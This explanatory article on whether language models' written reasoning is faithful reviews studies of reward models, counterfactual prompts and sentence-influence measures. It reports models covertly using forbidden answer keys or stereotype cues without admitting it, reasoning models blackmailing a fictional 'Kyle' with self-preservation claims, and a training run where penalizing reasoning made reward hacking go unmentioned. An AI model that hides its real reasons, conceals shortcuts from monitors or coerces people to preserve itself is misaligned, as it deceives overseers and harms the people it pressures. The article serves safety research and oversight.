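An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the policy to its answer. A reward model can't check this from the text alone, because two policies can write the same sentences for different reasons. Suppose the prompt for the pens question includes an answer key. One policy ignores the key, subtracts $4 from $24 and gets $20. The other copies $20 from the key and then writes a calculation that leads to it. If their explanations match word for word, the reward model receives the same input from both and must give them the same score.

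The same limit applies to any sentence score calculated from the prompt and the explanation, and to human raters who see only those. Dividing the reward model's score among the sentences doesn't help, because the shares only describe how the reward model judged the explanation. To learn what led the policy to its answer, someone has to change the prompt or the explanation and check whether the policy's answer changes.

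### A forbidden cue

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what happens when a reward model scores explanations but can't check whether they are faithful. They created two settings in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

In the first, Math Book, the policy answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the policy has to solve. The policy is told not to use the solutions. In the second, BiasQA, the policy chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing good reviews. The profession is the cue, and the policy is told not to rely on stereotypes about it.

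To check what a reward model prefers, the researchers first had a larger language model write three responses to each of 200 of the algebra problems: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using the solutions and a correct one that didn't mention them. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the correct responses lower when they admitted using the solutions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, both kinds of correct response got high scores. Penalizing a response for breaking an instruction is reasonable, but this reward model could do so only when the response admitted it.

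To find out whether the policy used the cue, the researchers also gave it a counterfactual prompt, which removed the cue by replacing the solution with one from an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, solved 18.1 percentage points more algebra problems when the solution was present. The share of explanations that acknowledged using it differed by only 1.6 points between the two prompts.

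They then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. The table gives percentages, and the difference between the two prompts is in percentage points.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Math Book: explanations that acknowledge the cue | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Math Book: difference in accuracy with and without the cue | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 56.7 | 72.4 |
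| BiasQA: explanations that acknowledge the cue | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| BiasQA: difference in stereotyped answers with and without the cue | 7.6 | 20.9 |

In the Math Book result, the policy's dependence on the forbidden solution didn't grow, even though accuracy rose while acknowledgement fell. Accuracy without the solution, inferred from the third row, rose even more, from about 56% to 79%, so the reward model was good at picking correct answers. With 254 test problems, the fall in acknowledgement amounts to about three responses. However, the reward model kept choosing answers that depended on the solution and almost never chose an explanation that mentioned it.

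BiasQA is stronger evidence that a reward model can make the problem worse. The profession's effect on the answer nearly tripled, while acknowledgement rose by only seven points. The acknowledgement rates are less certain for BiasQA, though, because the language model that detected acknowledgements matched human labels on 79% of a sample of responses, compared with 95% for Math Book.

### Giving the reward model evidence

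Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix this by adding evidence about the policy's behavior to the reward model's input. They compare the answer in each response with the answer in one of the policy's responses to the counterfactual prompt. If the answers differ, they add a disclaimer to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model needs no further training because it already penalizes such admissions.

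A stricter version adds the disclaimer only if the original answer matches the cue and the counterfactual answer doesn't. This requires knowing which answer the cue points to. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the stricter version closed 41% of the gap between results with and without the cue in Math Book, compared with 9% for the looser version. In BiasQA, the stricter version closed 71% of the gap and the looser version 32%.

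The researchers also used the reward model to train the policy. For each prompt, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of 10 responses and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring one. They then counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't acknowledge the cue and the policy gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, based on 16 responses per question.

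| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Disclaimer if the answers differ | 35.2 | 7.5 |
| Disclaimer only if the cue also predicts the answer | 32.5 | 11.7 |

The disclaimers worked well in BiasQA but hardly at all in Math Book. Results also varied with the reward model. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter one, ordinary training raised the rate to 34.0% in Math Book but lowered it to 9.8% in BiasQA.

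One weakness is that a changed answer doesn't prove that the cue mattered. With one response per problem, the untrained policy's rate of unfaithful explanations in Math Book was 24.8%, but the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. So the policy must have been right without the solution and wrong with it on at least 6.7% of problems. A correct solution is unlikely to cause that, so some answers probably changed just because the prompt did, and in those cases the disclaimer would be wrong.

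The method also adds the disclaimer to responses that honestly mention the cue, so it discourages using the cue more than it discourages hiding it. Someone also has to know in advance which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues call the need for good counterfactual prompts a core challenge, and suggest having language models find and rewrite sensitive parts of a prompt. Even then, the method would assess a whole response and wouldn't show which sentences misreport the policy's reasons.

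### Measuring a sentence's influence

The counterfactual prompt tests the effect of something outside the explanation. For a sentence within it, researchers can use the influence measure from the first section, which Bogdan and colleagues calculate as follows:

influence of sentence i = D(answers after a replacement with a different meaning ‖ answers after sentence i)

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

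D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two sentences as different if they are less similar than the median pair in the data.

Counting only the continuations that replace a sentence with one of different meaning can greatly change the result. In the pens example, the chance of reaching $20 was 0.90 before sentence 2, "That is over $20, so the discount applies", and 0.95 after it, which gives an influence of 0.02. Suppose 92 of 100 new continuations make the same point in other words, and only three of the other eight reach $20. Comparing those eight with the original raises the influence to 1.23. The sentence matters a great deal, but the plain comparison makes it look unimportant because the policy almost always makes this point. The drawback is that the new estimate depends on only eight continuations.

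Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence inside the model. They blocked all later text from attending to a given sentence, then recorded how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some difference is expected because blocking attention measures a direct effect, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Random variation in the continuations also lowers the correlation. Still, a claim that one sentence influenced another is more convincing if both methods support it.

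All of this evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten mathematics problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model always gives the same answer, resampling can't detect any influence.

### Ideas that come back

As the first section noted, a policy often returns to a removed idea later, because it still has the question and all the earlier sentences. This can hide the original sentence's influence. *Thought Branches* corrects for it by continuing to intervene. Each time a sentence with a similar meaning reappears, the researchers resample from that point. The number of interventions needed before the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then measure influence using only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

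corrected influence of sentence i = D(answers when no later sentence has a similar meaning ‖ answers after sentence i)

They applied this to a scenario in which a language model can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Four reasoning models each produced 20 explanations that ended in blackmail. Some included statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to give the motive.

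The ordinary measure gave similar values to all kinds of sentences. After the correction, plans to threaten Kyle stood out as more influential, while statements about self-preservation had an influence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, taking about one to four interventions. The paper suggests that they were mostly justifications after the fact. A reader who believed the stated motive would probably have misunderstood why the models chose blackmail.

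The correction is also imperfect, because continuations that never return to an idea may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter. Those differences, rather than the missing idea, may cause some of the change in the answers.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on where it comes from. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or otherwise discouraged blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other explanations had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A test with handwritten edits can therefore make written reasoning look less influential than it is.

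### Influence spread over many sentences

A hidden cue can also affect an explanation without any single sentence being responsible. *Thought Branches* tested a 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. It selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, found an explanation that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

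The researchers then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of the explanation, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The more of the explanation the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at a particular sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the explanations they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

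This is a serious problem for sentence scores because each sentence could be true, relevant and only slightly one-sided, so a process reward model might not give any of them a low score. Influence scores would show that the text helped to produce the answer, but not that a hint had shaped the text. Detecting the hint's effect required comparing prompts with and without it.

### When the written reasoning affects the answer

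How much the answer depends on the explanation also varies with the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took explanations that had led to correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some errors changed a number or an arithmetic operation, while others were verbal, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

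The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each of three models followed the error and its normal accuracy, both in percent. The tasks are primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Tasks | Gemma 9B: accuracy | Gemma 9B: followed error | Llama 8B: accuracy | Llama 8B: followed error | DeepSeek 7B: accuracy | DeepSeek 7B: followed error |
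|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 | 20.2 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on tasks they found harder. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the global facts category. The DeepSeek model, whose training emphasized reasoning, followed far fewer errors, and its rate didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

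Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, though. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard, yet it followed 12.4% of errors and Gemma followed 40.9%. The kind of error may account for part of this, because the main GSM8K test used only changed numbers and operations. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic with Gemma:

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Harder multistep arithmetic |
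|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty increased both rates. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. That understates the importance of the kind of error in at least one case, because on the harder arithmetic a changed number misled Gemma more than three times as often as a false statement did.

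The gap between tasks may also be smaller than it appears in the main results. Two people checked a sample of 500 continuations and found that some of Gemma's apparent failures on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% in the paper's labels. The three sets of tasks stayed in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

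Jia and Mu's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so the text carries no signal for anyone monitoring the model. The question and all the steps before the error remained in place, so the model could have used them to redo the faulty step without commenting on it. The errors were also inserted, not written by the model, so ignoring them doesn't show that it ignores its own reasoning. They were unlike anything the model would normally write, and the results in *Thought Branches* suggest that such edits have less effect than a model's own sentences.

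The result for hard tasks is more informative because the inserted text clearly changed the answer. But Jia and Mu note that they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. For example, a model could write an accurate account of how it solved an easy problem and still get the right answer after someone corrupted that account.

### Influence is not correctness

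In the pens example, the most influential sentence is false, and the true remark about discounts has no effect. True sentences can also lead a policy towards a wrong answer. One problem in Bogdan and colleagues' study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model noted that the number has five digits and that four binary digits can represent each one, so it initially pursued the answer 20. Both statements are true, but the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, 110, so the answer is 19. Both statements should receive high correctness scores, even though they misled the model.

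Neither kind of score shows that an explanation is faithful. A policy can copy its answer from the math book and add a correct calculation, so that every sentence is true. In the experiment with the professor's hint, the sentences influenced the answer but left out the reason the model had written them. A policy trained to write influential sentences could earn high scores with such explanations, or with a false statement that determines the answer.

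### Penalizing what the policy admits

Using sentence scores in the training reward can also make explanations less faithful. Google saw a version of this when it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

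Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

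If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones grew about fourfold:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1

For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 88.8 to 80.1, or about 10%. Its use of the terms fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also wrote about its remaining shortcuts more briefly or in less obvious words. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that the model was improving.

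In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the part of the system that gave the penalty, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, although it is only one comparison between small runs.

Ferreira and colleagues' reward model created the same incentive by giving lower scores to responses that admitted using the forbidden solutions. Scoring each sentence separately could strengthen that incentive. A penalty on a whole response discourages both the shortcut and the admission. But if a process reward model gives a low score only to the sentence "I'll copy the answer from the solutions", the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving out that sentence while still copying the answer.
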